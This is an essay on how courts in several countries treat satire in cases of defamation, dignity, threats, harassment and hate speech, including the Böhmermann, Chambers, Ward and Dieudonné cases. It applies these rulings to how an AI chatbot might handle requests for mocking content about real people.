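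Pauline Hanson, an Australian member of parliament who had attacked Asian immigration, had more success against a comic song about her. In August 1997 Triple J, the national broadcaster's youth station, began playing "Back Door Man", which Simon Hunt had made by cutting up recordings of her. Hunt was a lecturer in sound and film who performed as Pauline Pantsdown. The Independent reported that the song quickly became the station's most requested. The station's program manager said in Green Left's *Appeal rejected in battle of the Paulines* (1998) that the song was "incredibly obvious" as a cut-up and that presenters told listeners it was one before playing it. Hanson still obtained an order on 1 September that stopped the broadcasts. The Queensland Court of Appeal's *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v Hanson* (1998) left the order in place, holding that a comic song could still defame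 her.

Part of the explanation is that the recording used Hanson's own voice, and radio listeners can't turn back to check a line. The legal question was also different. Queensland's defamation statute covered suggestions that would lead people to ridicule or despise somebody, so a listener who saw the joke could still contribute to the harm. Texas law also mentions ridicule in its definition of libel, but the First Amendment stopped Whitten and Isaacks from winning on that basis. The Australian broadcaster had no protection as strong as the First Amendment.

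Timing also mattered, because Hanson was asking for a temporary ban before any trial, which American courts almost never grant against speech. The English and American judges, by contrast, used their early rulings to spare publishers the cost of a trial. A developer who adopts "the reasonable-reader test" still has to choose between testing whether people would believe the joke and testing whether they would think less of its target. Applying the second test would rule out a great deal of political satire, whose purpose is to make people think less of politicians.

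### *The Onion*'s case against labels

In a 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court, the satirical news website *The Onion* argued against requiring labels on parody. It was supporting Anthony Novak, who had made a Facebook page resembling that of the police department in Parma, Ohio. Justia's *The Onion Files Amicus Brief in Support of Parody* describes one of his posts, which advertised a "pedophile reform event" with a "no means no" station. The police arrested him, and after his prosecution failed, he sued them.

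Novak lost in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. It gave the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate clearly established rights (ABA Journal, *Claiming to have 4.3 trillion readers, the Onion supports parodist*). According to Weintraub's *Area Man Defends the Rights of Satirists* (2022), one of the court's reasons was that Novak had deleted comments identifying the page as a parody, which made the joke harder to recognise.

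*The Onion* replied that parody has to fool people first. History News Network's *The Writer of "The Onion" SCOTUS Brief Takes Parody Seriously* recounts the argument that readers begin by believing the text, then notice the trick and "laugh at their own gullibility". On this view, a disclaimer at the top spoils the joke by preventing that initial belief, and a reasonable reader doesn't need one. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023, so it never ruled on the argument. The Sixth Circuit had been deciding whether the officers should pay damages, not whether all parodists must label their work.

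The argument's weakness is that some readers never reach the second step. A footnote in *New Times v. Isaacks* gives examples of people *The Onion* had fooled. A Beijing newspaper reported that Congress would leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. A sheriff's department in Michigan issued an urgent warning about telemarketing by al-Qaeda. Carol Kolb, *The Onion*'s editor at the time, said that people believed its stories "every single day".

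Those mistakes mostly embarrassed the people who made them. When a false story is about an identifiable person, the reader's mistake harms the target, as Farah and Corsi said had happened to them. *The Onion* is right that a compulsory label would ruin much deadpan satire, but its argument works best when the target is an institution or when the text eventually gives the reader a clue that it is a joke. The argument is much weaker for a plausible report that a named shopkeeper has poisoned a customer. Whether satire needs a label to be satire is a separate question from what a label can achieve when a law requires it or a chatbot adds it.

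### Jokes that imply a fact

A text can be obviously false throughout and still leave readers believing something damaging. Suppose that in a sketch, Mayor Holt flies to the moon in a cement mixer and a paving company hands her £40,000 there. Nobody will believe she went to the moon, but some readers may well conclude that she takes bribes from paving companies.

The dissenting judge in *Pring* made this objection in 1982. He accepted that the levitation and the televised performance were fantasy, but oral sex is a real act, and he thought *Penthouse* could not escape responsibility for alleging it by adding fantasy. The majority treated each scene as a single impossible event. Its decision is narrower than it seems, because Pring had limited her claim to the three scenes themselves to avoid answering questions about her sexual history. She could therefore no longer argue that the story implied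 she was generally promiscuous, and the court did not have to decide whether a fantastic story can make a believable accusation.

Under *Milkovich*, an implied fact can be enough, but judges still have to find the implication. Mr Justice Tugendhat's reasoning about the charity ball was that readers would not expect to find a grave accusation in a joke. That is often true, but it is risky as a general rule because it would protect satirists most when their accusations were worst. In a passage cited to Mr Justice Tugendhat, another English judge had written, "Many a true word is spoken in jest. Many false ones too." He had himself noted that the spoof diary contained true statements that readers were meant to accept, including that John had sung at Nelson Mandela's birthday party, so readers do take some facts from a piece they know to be a joke.

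In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that a court may hold a writer liable for a novel, even one with a disclaimer, if people who know the plaintiff would understand it as a disguised account of real events. These readers' knowledge makes the accusation more believable, whereas knowledge had the opposite effect in *Farah*. A cue list that simply counts background knowledge as a sign of satire will therefore misjudge the disguised novel.

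The D.C. Circuit's treatment of *Esquire*'s update offers a better way to find the implication. The update accused Farah and Corsi of spreading lies to sell books. The judges protected this as opinion because the magazine had set out the facts it relied on, so readers could judge for themselves. Their example was a writer who calls a man named Jones a liar and gives tax cheating as the reason. If Jones has recently been convicted of tax evasion, readers can decide whether the insult is fair, but the statement can be defamatory if it hints at further wrongdoing known only to the speaker.

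Removing the impossible details from the moon sketch leaves the claim that a named official has taken money from a named kind of company, which is specific, damaging and possible to check. If a court has already convicted Mayor Holt of taking the £40,000, the sketch exaggerates a known fact, and the biscuit tin is a comment on it. If everyone knows only that the roads are bad, the same sketch makes a new accusation, and adding more absurd details would not remove it. German courts examine this underlying message separately from its comic form. The word "implies" in the American test allows the same inquiry, but a model that stops once it has recognised the joke will never make it. The model also cannot tell from the sketch alone whether the bribe is already public knowledge.

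## Separating the message from its comic form, and weighing it against dignity

An American satirist is usually safe once a court decides that nobody could mistake the joke for fact. German judges go further by asking what the joke means and whether it degrades its target, and a satirist can lose on either point. The European Court of Human Rights also protects people from degrading jokes, but it weighs the joke against the harm instead of following fixed steps.

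### The core and form test

The German method goes back to a 1928 ruling of the Reichsgericht, the country's highest court until 1945. The court held that satire exaggerates by nature, so a judge has to strip off the satirical clothing to see what the author means. A headnote to a recent ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) sets out the modern test. The judge identifies the core of the statement (*Aussagekern*), then examines the core and its clothing (*Einkleidung*) separately for contempt towards the person caricatured.

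Suppose a newspaper prints a cartoon of Mayor Holt as a hippopotamus wallowing in a pothole on Station Road. A German judge would first set aside the comic exaggeration and state the message plainly, perhaps as "The mayor is content to leave the road as it is". The judge would then assess that sentence as if it had appeared in an editorial. It is a harsh opinion about how she does her job, so it is lawful. If the message were that she took £40,000 from a paving company, the judge would treat it as an allegation of fact.

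The judge would then consider whether drawing the mayor as a hippopotamus shows contempt for her as a person. The standard for the comic form is usually more lenient than the one for the message, because satire requires distortion. A politician has to tolerate being drawn as a hippopotamus. But if the cartoon showed the hippopotamus mating with the owner of the paving company, the drawing would probably be unlawful because of its form, even though the message that the two are too close would hardly change.

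The German Constitutional Court decided a case much like that in 1987. A satirical magazine had drawn Franz Josef Strauß, the prime minister of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig in a judge's robe. The political point was presumably that Strauß had the courts at his service, which a newspaper could have said outright. Two European judges described the ruling in their dissent in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). The German court accepted that the cartoons were art and refused to separate good art from bad. It still ruled against the magazine's side because it found that the cartoons were meant to deprive Strauß of his dignity by showing him in "bestial sexual conduct". Artistic freedom always gives way to human dignity in German law, so the quality of the political point could not change the outcome.

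Whether a work counts as art matters because the German constitution lets ordinary laws limit opinions but not art. According to a ruling published in the criminal-law journal HRRS, only other people's basic rights and other constitutional interests can limit artistic freedom. A work can easily qualify as art. In *Graffiti mit satirischem Charakter* (2024), the BayObLG, a Bavarian appeal court, treated a satirical graffito as art simply because painting is an established art form. The graffito showed a person with half a skull for a face and parts of a uniform resembling that of the SS. An AI policy can leave out the question of what counts as art, but the refusal to grade quality is worth keeping. Otherwise, a model might protect a polished epigram and refuse a clumsy limerick with the same message.

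The hardest part of the test is putting the message into words. Someone could read the same drawing as "Strauß controls the courts", which is a political opinion, or as "Strauß is an animal", which is close to pure contempt. The test at least requires judges to write down their reading, so that others can dispute it. If a model stated the message before deciding on a request, reviewers could check its reading in a similar way.

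### Two categories of insult

German law denies most protection to two kinds of insult. *Formalbeleidigung* is an insult whose form alone makes it abusive, usually because it uses a word so taboo that it degrades people in almost any context. *Schmähkritik*, or abusive criticism, is contempt with no real connection to any issue. *Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law (Part II)* describes it as derogatory statements "unrelated or entirely marginal to any political message", and gives the Strauß cartoon as an example.

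The name *Schmähkritik* is misleading, because criticism can be extremely abusive without falling into the category. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Stern/Strauß decision* (1990), on the description of Strauß as a "coerced democrat", drew the line where a speaker goes beyond polemical and overstated criticism "into belittlement of the person". The court's *Schutz der Meinungsfreiheit und Strafbarkeit wegen Beleidigung* (2022), on remarks about local officials in a regional newspaper's online forum, narrowed the category further. It now covers only groundless contempt with no reference to any issue, as in a private feud or some anonymous abuse online. Outside a few narrow exceptions, judges have to weigh free speech against the target's rights, and neither automatically wins.

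Suppose a resident writes that Mayor Holt is "a toad in a chain of office who has not filled a pothole since March". This is insulting, but it also criticizes her record on road repairs, so a German court would weigh the resident's freedom of expression against her dignity. If he instead posts twenty verses mocking her face because she once parked across his drive, the court is much more likely to find *Schmähkritik* (abusive criticism). Most satirists mock people over some issue, so this category covers less satire than its name suggests.

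Alpmann Schmidt's *Entscheidung des Monats* (2026), a digest for law students, adds attacks on human dignity as a third case that judges decide without weighing. It covers a Constitutional Court ruling of 11 December 2025 about somebody who had compared a headteacher and the Covid measures to a fascist system and its henchmen. The ruling bears on how judges interpret a message, although the remark was not satire. According to *Der Ton macht die Strafbarkeit* (2026), a case note on the ruling, a remark's meaning depends on its occasion and context as well as its wording. A model that matches insults against a list of taboo words would therefore apply the exception to nearly every case.

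### The Erdoğan poem

In 2016 the Turkish government summoned the German ambassador over a television joke about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Verfassungsblog's *Who is violating whom* (2022) calls the joke "rather lame". The comedian Jan Böhmermann responded on 31 March by reading his poem "Schmähkritik" on public television. He presented it as an example of something that even democratic Germany would not allow. The poem called Erdoğan "stupid, cowardly and uptight", in AP's translation, and accused him of paedophilia and bestiality, according to STOL's *Böhmermanns Erdogan-Gedicht bleibt weiter verboten*.

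Chancellor Angela Merkel allowed prosecutors to consider a charge of insulting a foreign head of state, but Böhmermann received no criminal penalty. In Erdoğan's civil case, a Hamburg court ordered Böhmermann not to repeat most of the poem, and an appeal court in the city agreed. W&V's *Böhmermanns "Schmähkritik" über Erdogan bleibt verboten* reports that the ban covered the severely demeaning and sexual passages. Böhmermann could still recite other lines, including the opening insult and the ones about oppressing minorities. Erdoğan had to accept crude criticism of how he governed, but the lines about goats had no basis in anything he had done in office.

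The German Bar Association (DAV) thought the courts had split a single work into parts. *Verfassungsbeschwerde des Herrn B* (2021), its submission on Böhmermann's constitutional complaint, applied the core and form test to the whole performance, including the introduction. On that reading, the message was criticism of Erdoğan's attitude to free speech, prompted by his reaction to the earlier joke, and the obscenities were its satirical form. The association therefore found no *Schmähkritik*, *Formalbeleidigung* or attack on human dignity.

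The disagreement is over whether to judge the performance as a whole or line by line. The whole performance has an obvious political message, which a line about bestiality lacks when read alone. The association's reading is closer to how the audience encountered the poem, but it also gives anyone a way to publish abuse by first announcing that the verses would be illegal. Judging line by line avoids that problem, but it damages jokes that need their worst line. It also suggests that a model asked for such a poem could write about jailed journalists and oppressed minorities and leave out the sex instead of refusing the whole request, an option that suits a chatbot better than a court.

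The Federal Court of Justice, which hears final appeals in civil cases, refused to let Böhmermann appeal further in 2019 because it saw no question of fundamental importance. On 26 January 2022 the Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint, so the Hamburg rulings stand (Etteldorf, 2022, *Federal Constitutional Court refuses to examine partial prohibition of poem*). The Constitutional Court never gave a full judgment on whether to read the poem as a whole or part by part.

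### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs satire

People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court decides whether the state's interference with free expression was "necessary in a democratic society", but it does not retry the satirist. When a reputation is at stake, it weighs Article 10 of the Convention, on expression, against Article 8, on private life. In principle the two rights deserve equal respect.

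The 2007 case from Austria concerned *Apocalypse*, a painting four and a half metres wide that Otto Mühl made for an exhibition in Vienna. It showed 33 people, including Mother Teresa, a cardinal and Mühl himself, in sexual positions. Their heads were enlarged newspaper photographs. One of them was Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament and former general secretary of the far-right Freedom Party. The painting showed him holding the penis of Jörg Haider, his party leader, while ejaculating on Mother Teresa. A visitor threw red paint over that part of the canvas, and Meischberger sued.

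The Vienna Commercial Court rejected his claim. It found that the painting, which resembled a comic strip, obviously did not represent reality. Most American courts would have rejected the claim on that finding alone, but the Austrian judge added that such an image could still be degrading and weighed the competing interests. The painting could be seen as a counter-attack on a party that had strongly criticised Mühl's work. The Court of Appeal found no satirical message at all and banned the artists' association from showing the painting again, with no limit of time or place.

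The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the association by four votes to three. It called the portrayal a caricature "using satirical elements" and thought it concerned Meischberger's position as a politician, not his private life. It also pointed to the number of people in the painting, the red paint and the unlimited scope of the ban. The majority said that Meischberger had to tolerate more because he was a politician, which is hard to reconcile with its counting in the painting's favour that hardly anybody remembered him. Mühl also could not have relied on the red paint when he made the picture.

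The three dissenting judges disagreed about whether the painting was satire. Judge Loucaides saw only "a senseless, disgusting combination of lewd images". He thought a picture was satirical only if the viewer could detect some criticism in it, whatever the painter intended. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that the painting could be satire with a message, but thought it violated Meischberger's dignity. They relied on the Strauß decision and thought that "one cannot be excessively excessive". They also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt on a kind of picture that anyone with an image generator can now make, a computerised image showing a celebrity naked. Barendt would not protect a magazine that used such an image, even as a parody of the celebrity's interview.

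*Eon v. France* (2013) involved a much milder insult. In February 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy told a farmer who would not shake his hand, "Casse toi pov'con" ("Get lost, you sad prick"). The phrase became famous. That August, when Sarkozy visited Laval, Hervé Eon waved a small placard with the same words. A French court convicted him of insulting the president and imposed a suspended fine of €30. It reasoned that if he had wanted to give a lesson in manners, he would have put something like "you shouldn't say" in front of the phrase.

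The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by six votes to one. Read literally, the placard was only an insult, and the French government argued that it expressed no opinion. But the court took into account that Eon, a left-wing activist who had just lost a campaign to stop the deportation of a Turkish family, was repeating the president's own words back to him. The judges treated this as "irreverent satire" on a matter of public concern, and thought that even a small criminal penalty could discourage other satirists. A classifier given only the three words on the placard would lack the context the court relied on.

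In *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022), an opposition politician in Elvas had posted three cartoons on his blog. They showed the mayor as a white-haired donkey in a suit and a female councillor as a bare-breasted sow in lace stockings, suspenders and high heels, surrounded by naked pigs. The local court held that an average viewer in a Western society of Catholic tradition would see a woman of bad reputation. It also inferred from the animals' positions that the cartoonist was alleging an affair. The court fined the politician €1,800 and ordered him and two others to pay the councillor €2,500 between them.

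The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation. They saw no hint of an affair, because the donkey and the sow never kissed, touched or communicated. The cartoons belonged to a series about local politics, the blogger's comments did not mention the councillor's private life, and the artist had mocked the whole council. Portugal's government had argued that protecting the drawings would help perpetuate discrimination against women. The judges conceded that the cartoons echoed "certain regrettable stereotypes relating to women in power" (English summary, *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal*, 2022), but still found them within the limits of satire.

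The judges' argument that the other pigs were naked too is their least convincing, since only the woman wore lingerie. Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights*, places the ruling on the line between permissible political satire and unlawful sexist hate speech. A cartoonist can attack women in general by attacking one official, and a court that weighs only her reputation does not account for the harm to women in general.

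### The factors in the balance

The Portuguese judgment lists the criteria national courts should use when expression conflicts with private life. They include the publication's contribution to a debate of general interest, how well known the target is, the target's earlier conduct, and the publication's content, form and consequences. In cases about expression, the Strasbourg court also considers how severe the penalty was. The satire judgments show how judges apply the main factors.

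| Factor | What judges look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | Whether the target chose a position that invites scrutiny | The councillor in Elvas had to tolerate caricature |
| Public interest | Whether the joke concerns politics or another shared issue | Eon's placard followed a dispute over a deportation |
| Intimate or sexual content | Whether the joke exposes or invents private conduct | Strauß won over the copulating pigs; Meischberger lost |
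| Form and context | Whether the insult belongs to a larger work or answers something | Eon repeated the president's words |
| Reach | How many people probably saw it | The Portuguese courts never examined how popular the blog was |
| Severity of the sanction | Whether a lighter response would have been enough | Strasbourg objected to a ban without limits and to criminal fines |

A developer cannot copy the results of these cases directly, because the Strasbourg court judges the sanction as well as the speech. Its ruling that France should not have convicted Eon does not mean that a chatbot must write his placard. A refusal takes some of the user's time, whereas a conviction can bring a fine and a criminal record. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in another case, which Strasbourg decided in 2007, the Austrian courts had convicted a journalist of defamation over a satirical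 article, fined him, and ordered his publisher to pay compensation and print the judgment. But a court's order binds the parties to one dispute, while a developer's rule against a type of joke applies to every user at once. The nearest equivalent to a proportionate sanction is the smallest change that removes the harm, such as dropping one line.

### Whether weighing is worth its uncertainty

The best reason to weigh expression against dignity is that doing so can address the harm that the fact test missed in *Hustler v. Falwell*, since Meischberger did not need to show that anyone believed the painted scene had happened. The difference matters most for private people. A sexual fantasy about a named classmate, full of impossible details, passes a test that considers only facts. A judge who weighs the interests would see that the classmate has no public role, that the text contributes to no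 debate and that its content is intimate, and would find little to weigh against the classmate's dignity.

Weighing the message against dignity makes it hard for satirists to predict the result. One Austrian court found *Apocalypse* lawful, two higher courts sided with Meischberger, and seven European judges then split four to three. Strauß won over a drawing of two pigs, while Meischberger lost over a more explicit picture that included his photograph. This may be because Strauß was a main target and Meischberger was one figure among 33, but a cartoonist could hardly have known beforehand that this would matter. A judge's taste can also affect the weighing, since a judge who finds a picture disgusting may stop looking for its message, as Judge Loucaides seems to have done.

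A satirist who cannot predict how a court will rule may leave out lawful jokes as well as unlawful ones. If a model policy were equally unpredictable, users who made similar requests would get different answers. German law reduces this problem by combining rules with weighing. Judges rule against a few narrowly defined kinds of insult almost automatically, and weigh the rest after stating the message. A developer could use the narrow categories as fixed limits, and sexual humiliation of a real person is the clearest candidate. The model would then weigh harsh jokes about what people do in public life, and should start out in favour of writing them.

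## Telling mockery from harassment, threats and hatred

Whether a joke is defamatory depends mainly on what it means and whether that is true. Cases about threats, harassment and hatred depend instead on who received the words, how often, what the speaker knew and what the words were likely to cause. A true statement can frighten someone, and a harmless limerick about Mayor Holt's singing can become part of a crime if the writer texts it to her every night.

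### Threats

In January 2010 bad weather closed Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster. Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, was due to fly from there nine days later to meet a woman he had got to know on Twitter. He had about 600 followers, and in a public tweet he gave the airport "a week and a bit to get your shit together" and wrote that otherwise he was "blowing the airport sky high!!"

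Five days later an off-duty security manager found the tweet while searching for mentions of the airport. His superior graded the threat "non-credible" but followed procedure and told the airport police. They only referred it to the South Yorkshire force, whose officers arrested Chambers at work. Magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message over a public network and, as Press Gazette reported, fined him £385 plus £600 in costs. The Crown Court called the tweet "menacing per se" and upheld the conviction.

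The High Court of Justice overturned the conviction in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012). It held that a message is not menacing if the people who receive it, or could reasonably be expected to see it, would "brush it aside as a silly joke". That is different from asking whether they would believe it. The judges pointed out that a telephone operator in the 1930s might have doubted that a caller could carry out his threats and still have been afraid of him. Absurdity therefore protects a satirist less reliably in a case about menacing messages than in a libel case.

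Several things about the tweet counted in Chambers's favour. He had posted it under his own name and had not sent it to the airport, and a terrorist was unlikely to give hundreds of people a week's notice. The judges also thought the language and punctuation were wrong for a serious warning. They considered how people had reacted, and no follower seems to have been alarmed and nobody at the airport had treated the tweet as urgent. American judges in the satire cases gave little weight to real readers' mistakes, but a law against menacing messages is meant to prevent fear, so it makes sense to check whether anyone was afraid. A chatbot asked to write the tweet would not have had this evidence, because nobody would have read the tweet yet.

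The judges dealt only briefly with Chambers's state of mind, because they had already decided that the tweet was not menacing. A prosecutor must prove that the sender intended menace or recognised a risk of frightening a reasonable member of the public. The judges thought such proof unlikely if the sender may have meant the message as a joke, even "a poor joke in bad taste".

The US Supreme Court reached a similar position on state of mind eleven years later, in a case that did not involve humor. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer, known in court as C.W., and opened new accounts when she blocked him, according to the ABA Journal. A Colorado court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for stalking. Howe, in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, reports that the justices voted seven to two to reject the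 state courts' test, which considered only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

The First Amendment requires proof that the defendant had "some understanding of his statements' threatening nature", according to the ruling quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Recklessness is enough to meet this requirement. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) explains that a reckless speaker knows others could take the words as threatening violence and delivers them anyway. The justices sent the case back to Colorado without deciding whether Counterman had been reckless.

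This rule protects a clumsy joker who fails to see how the words will sound, even if the recipient is terrified. It suits a criminal court, which has to decide whether somebody deserves prison, better than a chatbot, which rarely knows what its user intends or understands. The limerick about Mayor Holt, for example, gives her home address and promises to "resurface" her on Friday night. Unlike Chambers's tweet, it names a person, a place and a time, and she might well be frightened whatever the user meant. A chatbot could leave out the address and the time and keep the joke about the roads.

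### Harassment

English law treats mockery as harassment only if it forms a course of conduct and the person responsible knows, or ought to know, that it amounts to harassment. Harassment includes causing the target alarm or distress.

The Colorado stalking statute used against Counterman is stricter about the effect on the target. It covers repeated communications made in a way that would "cause a reasonable person to suffer serious emotional distress" and that actually cause the target such distress, according to the text quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Past Paper Hero's study guide *Counterman v. Colorado* reports that C.W. had stopped going out alone and cancelled performances. Neither law requires the messages to be false or makes an exception for funny ones.

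Suppose the local paper prints a limerick about Mayor Holt's singing at the carol service. It would be hard to find a course of conduct or serious distress here, because the paper has printed the limerick once, for its readers rather than for the mayor, and she can turn the page. Now suppose a neighbour texts her the same limerick at three every morning and changes his number whenever she blocks him. The words are the same, but he is sending them repeatedly and directly to her, and he knows from being blocked that she wants him to stop.

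Jokes published to everybody can still be harassment, for example if somebody posts a new one about the same private person every day for a year. But a satirist who publishes one piece about a politician is far from breaking either law. A classifier that checks messages one at a time will miss a neighbour who sends thirty limericks, because each is harmless on its own. English law also makes it an offence to use a public network "persistently" to cause annoyance or needless anxiety, so a classifier would need to check messages together to detect that offence too.

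### A comedian and a disabled child

Repetition is harder to judge when a comedian tells the same joke to a different audience each night and the target hears it from his classmates. Jérémy Gabriel, from Quebec, was born with Treacher Collins syndrome, which affected the shape of his head and left him deaf. A hearing aid fixed to the bone let him learn to speak and sing, and as a child he performed for the Pope and with Céline Dion.

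The comedian Mike Ward mocked Gabriel in online videos, one of which animated a photograph of the boy and had him complain about "a mouth that won't shut". From 2010 to 2013 Ward also toured a show with a routine about celebrities he called "sacred cows". He introduced Gabriel as "the kid with the subwoofer on his head". He told the audience he had defended the boy's bad singing because he thought the boy was dying, but five years later "he's still not dead!" Ward joked that he had then tried and failed to drown him, and that when he looked up what was wrong with the boy, he found that "He's ugly!"

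Ward sold about 135,000 tickets. Gabriel was thirteen when he came across the videos, and pupils at his new school repeated the jokes to him. He became isolated and thought repeatedly of suicide. Quebec's Human Rights Tribunal awarded Gabriel $35,000 after finding that Ward had discriminated against him, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the award.

In *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that result by five votes to four. The majority had a narrow reason that was enough by itself. The Tribunal had found that Ward picked Gabriel because he was famous, and fame is not a ground of discrimination under Quebec's Charter of human rights. The judges nevertheless went on to set a two-part test for cases where free expression conflicts with the right to dignity:

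1. Would a reasonable person who knew the context view the words as inciting others to vilify the target, or to "detest their humanity", because of a characteristic such as disability or race?
2. Would that person think the words likely to lead to discriminatory treatment of the target?

A complainant has to satisfy both parts. The judges took most of this from *Whatcott*, their 2013 decision about a man who distributed anti-gay flyers. In that case the court upheld a ban on hate speech but struck out the part covering anything that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity" of a group. Two of Whatcott's four flyers broke the narrower law. They portrayed gay people as disease carriers and child abusers and called for discrimination against them. The other two were offensive but did not break the law.

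Ridicule will rarely satisfy this test. The majority reasoned that mockery can make an audience feel superior without making it deny anyone's humanity, and that people who have bought tickets for a dark comedy show don't take everything in it at face value. The judges said that artists get no more protection than anybody else, but they thought Ward's jokes exploited the audience's discomfort for a laugh and "did little more than that". They did not treat the bullying at school as proof of a likely effect, because Ward had not encouraged it.

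The four dissenting judges would have asked whether the jokes were likely to cause serious harm to a reasonable person in Gabriel's circumstances. They thought that jokes about drowning a disabled boy drew on an old idea that disabled people are disposable burdens. They considered Ward's intentions irrelevant. They also rejected the argument that he had treated Gabriel like any other celebrity, because what he mocked about Gabriel could not be separated from the disability.

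The majority replied that judging words from the target's position would create a right not to be offended. Sirota, in *We were a vote away from devastating our free-speech rights*, was similarly alarmed by the dissent. The risk is real, although the dissenters required serious harm, not hurt feelings. The majority's weak point is its choice of audience. The adults in the theatre had paid for dark comedy and knew what Ward was like, but anyone could watch his videos free online, including thirteen-year-olds at Gabriel's school.

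A developer may need both approaches. The majority's test suits a published routine about a group or a celebrity. But if a pupil asks a chatbot for ten jokes about a classmate's hearing aid, the likely reader is the classmate, and the dissenters' question works better. The majority itself noted that Gabriel might have had other claims, in defamation or under the Charter's separate protection against harassment, though it expressed no view on his chances. So a joke that doesn't incite hatred under the majority's test may still be part of a campaign of bullying.

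### Two failed claims of humour in Strasbourg

In December 2008, Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala, a French comedian who had also stood for the European Parliament, ended a show in Paris by bringing Robert Faurisson on stage. French courts had repeatedly convicted Faurisson for his claims about the Holocaust, chiefly that the Nazi gas chambers had not existed. Dieudonné told the audience that a critic had called an earlier performance "the biggest anti-Semitic rally since the Second World War" and that he wanted to do better. An actor in striped pyjamas with a yellow star gave Faurisson a "prize for unfrequentability and insolence", a three-branched candlestick with an apple on each branch, and Dieudonné urged the audience to clap harder.

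French judges convicted Dieudonné of publicly insulting Jewish people and fined him €10,000. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that neither he nor Faurisson had used insulting words. In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), the Court accepted the French courts' view that the meaning of the words depended on the staging. Faurisson had told the audience that the law forbade him to explain his ideas, then called his opponents "affirmationists" and invited people to spell the word as they pleased. The judges took this as a pun on *sionistes*, French for "Zionists". They also noted that Dieudonné had not distanced himself from his guest and had called the pyjamas a "garment of light".

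The court applied Article 17 of the Convention, which stops people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others, and by a majority declared the complaint inadmissible, according to its press release, *European Convention on Human Rights does not protect negationist and anti-Semitic performances*. ("Negationist" means Holocaust-denying.) This is a drastic step because it removes protection altogether, without the usual weighing of the performance against other people's rights. It was easier to justify here because the court found the show "unmistakably" antisemitic, according to its statement quoted in The Forward's *Dieudonne Free Speech Appeal Dumped by Europe Rights Court*.

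The second case concerned a T-shirt that a man from Sorgues, in the south of France, ordered for the third birthday of his nephew Jihad, who was born on 11 September 2009. It had "je suis une bombe!" on the front ("I am a bomb", which in colloquial French can also mean "I'm gorgeous") and "Jihad, born on 11 September" on the back. The boy wore it to nursery school at his uncle's request. Two adults noticed it when they dressed him after he used the toilet, and the mayor reported it to the prosecutor.

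A court in Avignon acquitted the uncle and the boy's mother because the boy had worn the shirt for one afternoon and only two people had read it. The appeal court in Nîmes convicted both of glorifying wilful killing. It gave the uncle a suspended two-month sentence and a €4,000 fine, according to the full French judgment, *Z.B. c. France* (2021). The appeal judges gave great weight to the missing year of birth, which would have suggested that the shirt referred to the child rather than the attacks of 2001. They also said that the death of others could not be a subject for jokes. The European Court of Human Rights did not go as far as that principle, which would rule out black comedy.

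According to the English summary, *Z.B. v. France* (2021), the court refused to apply Article 17 because the slogans did not obviously aim to destroy anyone's rights. It then weighed the case and unanimously found no violation. The joke did not contribute to any public debate, and the uncle did not claim it did. He had used a three-year-old who could not understand the message, at a nursery school, a few months after a terrorist had killed three children at another school. His lack of links to terrorism made no difference.

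ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, had intervened to defend the freedom to joke, even in bad taste. Strasbourg Observers (2021), an academic blog, called the judgment "uninspiring and even flawed" for deferring too much to the French authorities. The criticism seems fair, because nobody identified a person whom the shirt was likely to win over to terrorism, and the two adults who read it disapproved. The uncle would have had a good chance of winning under a test like Canada's, which depends on likely effects. But as in Eon's case, the Strasbourg judges were reviewing a punishment, so the ruling is weak authority for a general ban on such jokes.

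### Imitating hatred in order to mock it

A satirist may write in a bigot's voice so that readers laugh at the bigot, as Defoe did with his High Church zealot. A sincere bigot could use the same sentences, so the difference lies in who ends up looking ridiculous and whether the piece gives readers some reason to reject the speaker.

The mock pest-control notice that lists an ethnic minority among the town's vermin is simply abuse in official language if it stops there. In another version, a Councillor Grubb signs the notice and apologises that the surgery, the bus depot and the pest-control department have closed because all the staff have been removed. The insult is still there in full, but the joke is now on Grubb. A classifier that reacts only to the comparison with vermin would flag both versions.

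Dieudonné said he had been doing something of this kind. He argued that it was a farce for a Jewish deportee to honour a man who denied that such a deportee had existed. That reading is possible in theory, and another comedian might have made a good sketch of it, with an actor playing a pompous denier who cannot explain who is handing him the prize. But in Paris the denier was real, appeared as himself and left to applause, while the deportee was caricatured. Who is imitated and who is applauded is a more useful guide than the comedian's account of what he meant, especially as Dieudonné's explanations changed between the police interviews and the trial.

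Ward hinted at a similar defence in a 2012 television interview, when he said of the Gabriel jokes that people laugh "and then I judge people for laughing over it". A routine could be written to make an audience notice its own cruelty, but the transcript of this one contains no criticism of the audience, and in the video Ward imitated the boy's voice. The majority protected him because the jokes were unlikely to cause discrimination, and the jokes did not have to satirise prejudice to meet that test.

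Short texts are the hardest to classify. The shirt from Sorgues had no space for a second voice, so the French courts relied on context to decide whether it was a proud uncle's tasteless pun or praise for a massacre. A model shown only the two slogans could not determine that the child's name and birthday were real.

### What the text does not contain

The words of a joke supply only part of what a judge uses in these cases.

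| Wrong | What the text may show | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A named victim, a place, a time, the tone | Who receives it, how they react, what the sender realised |
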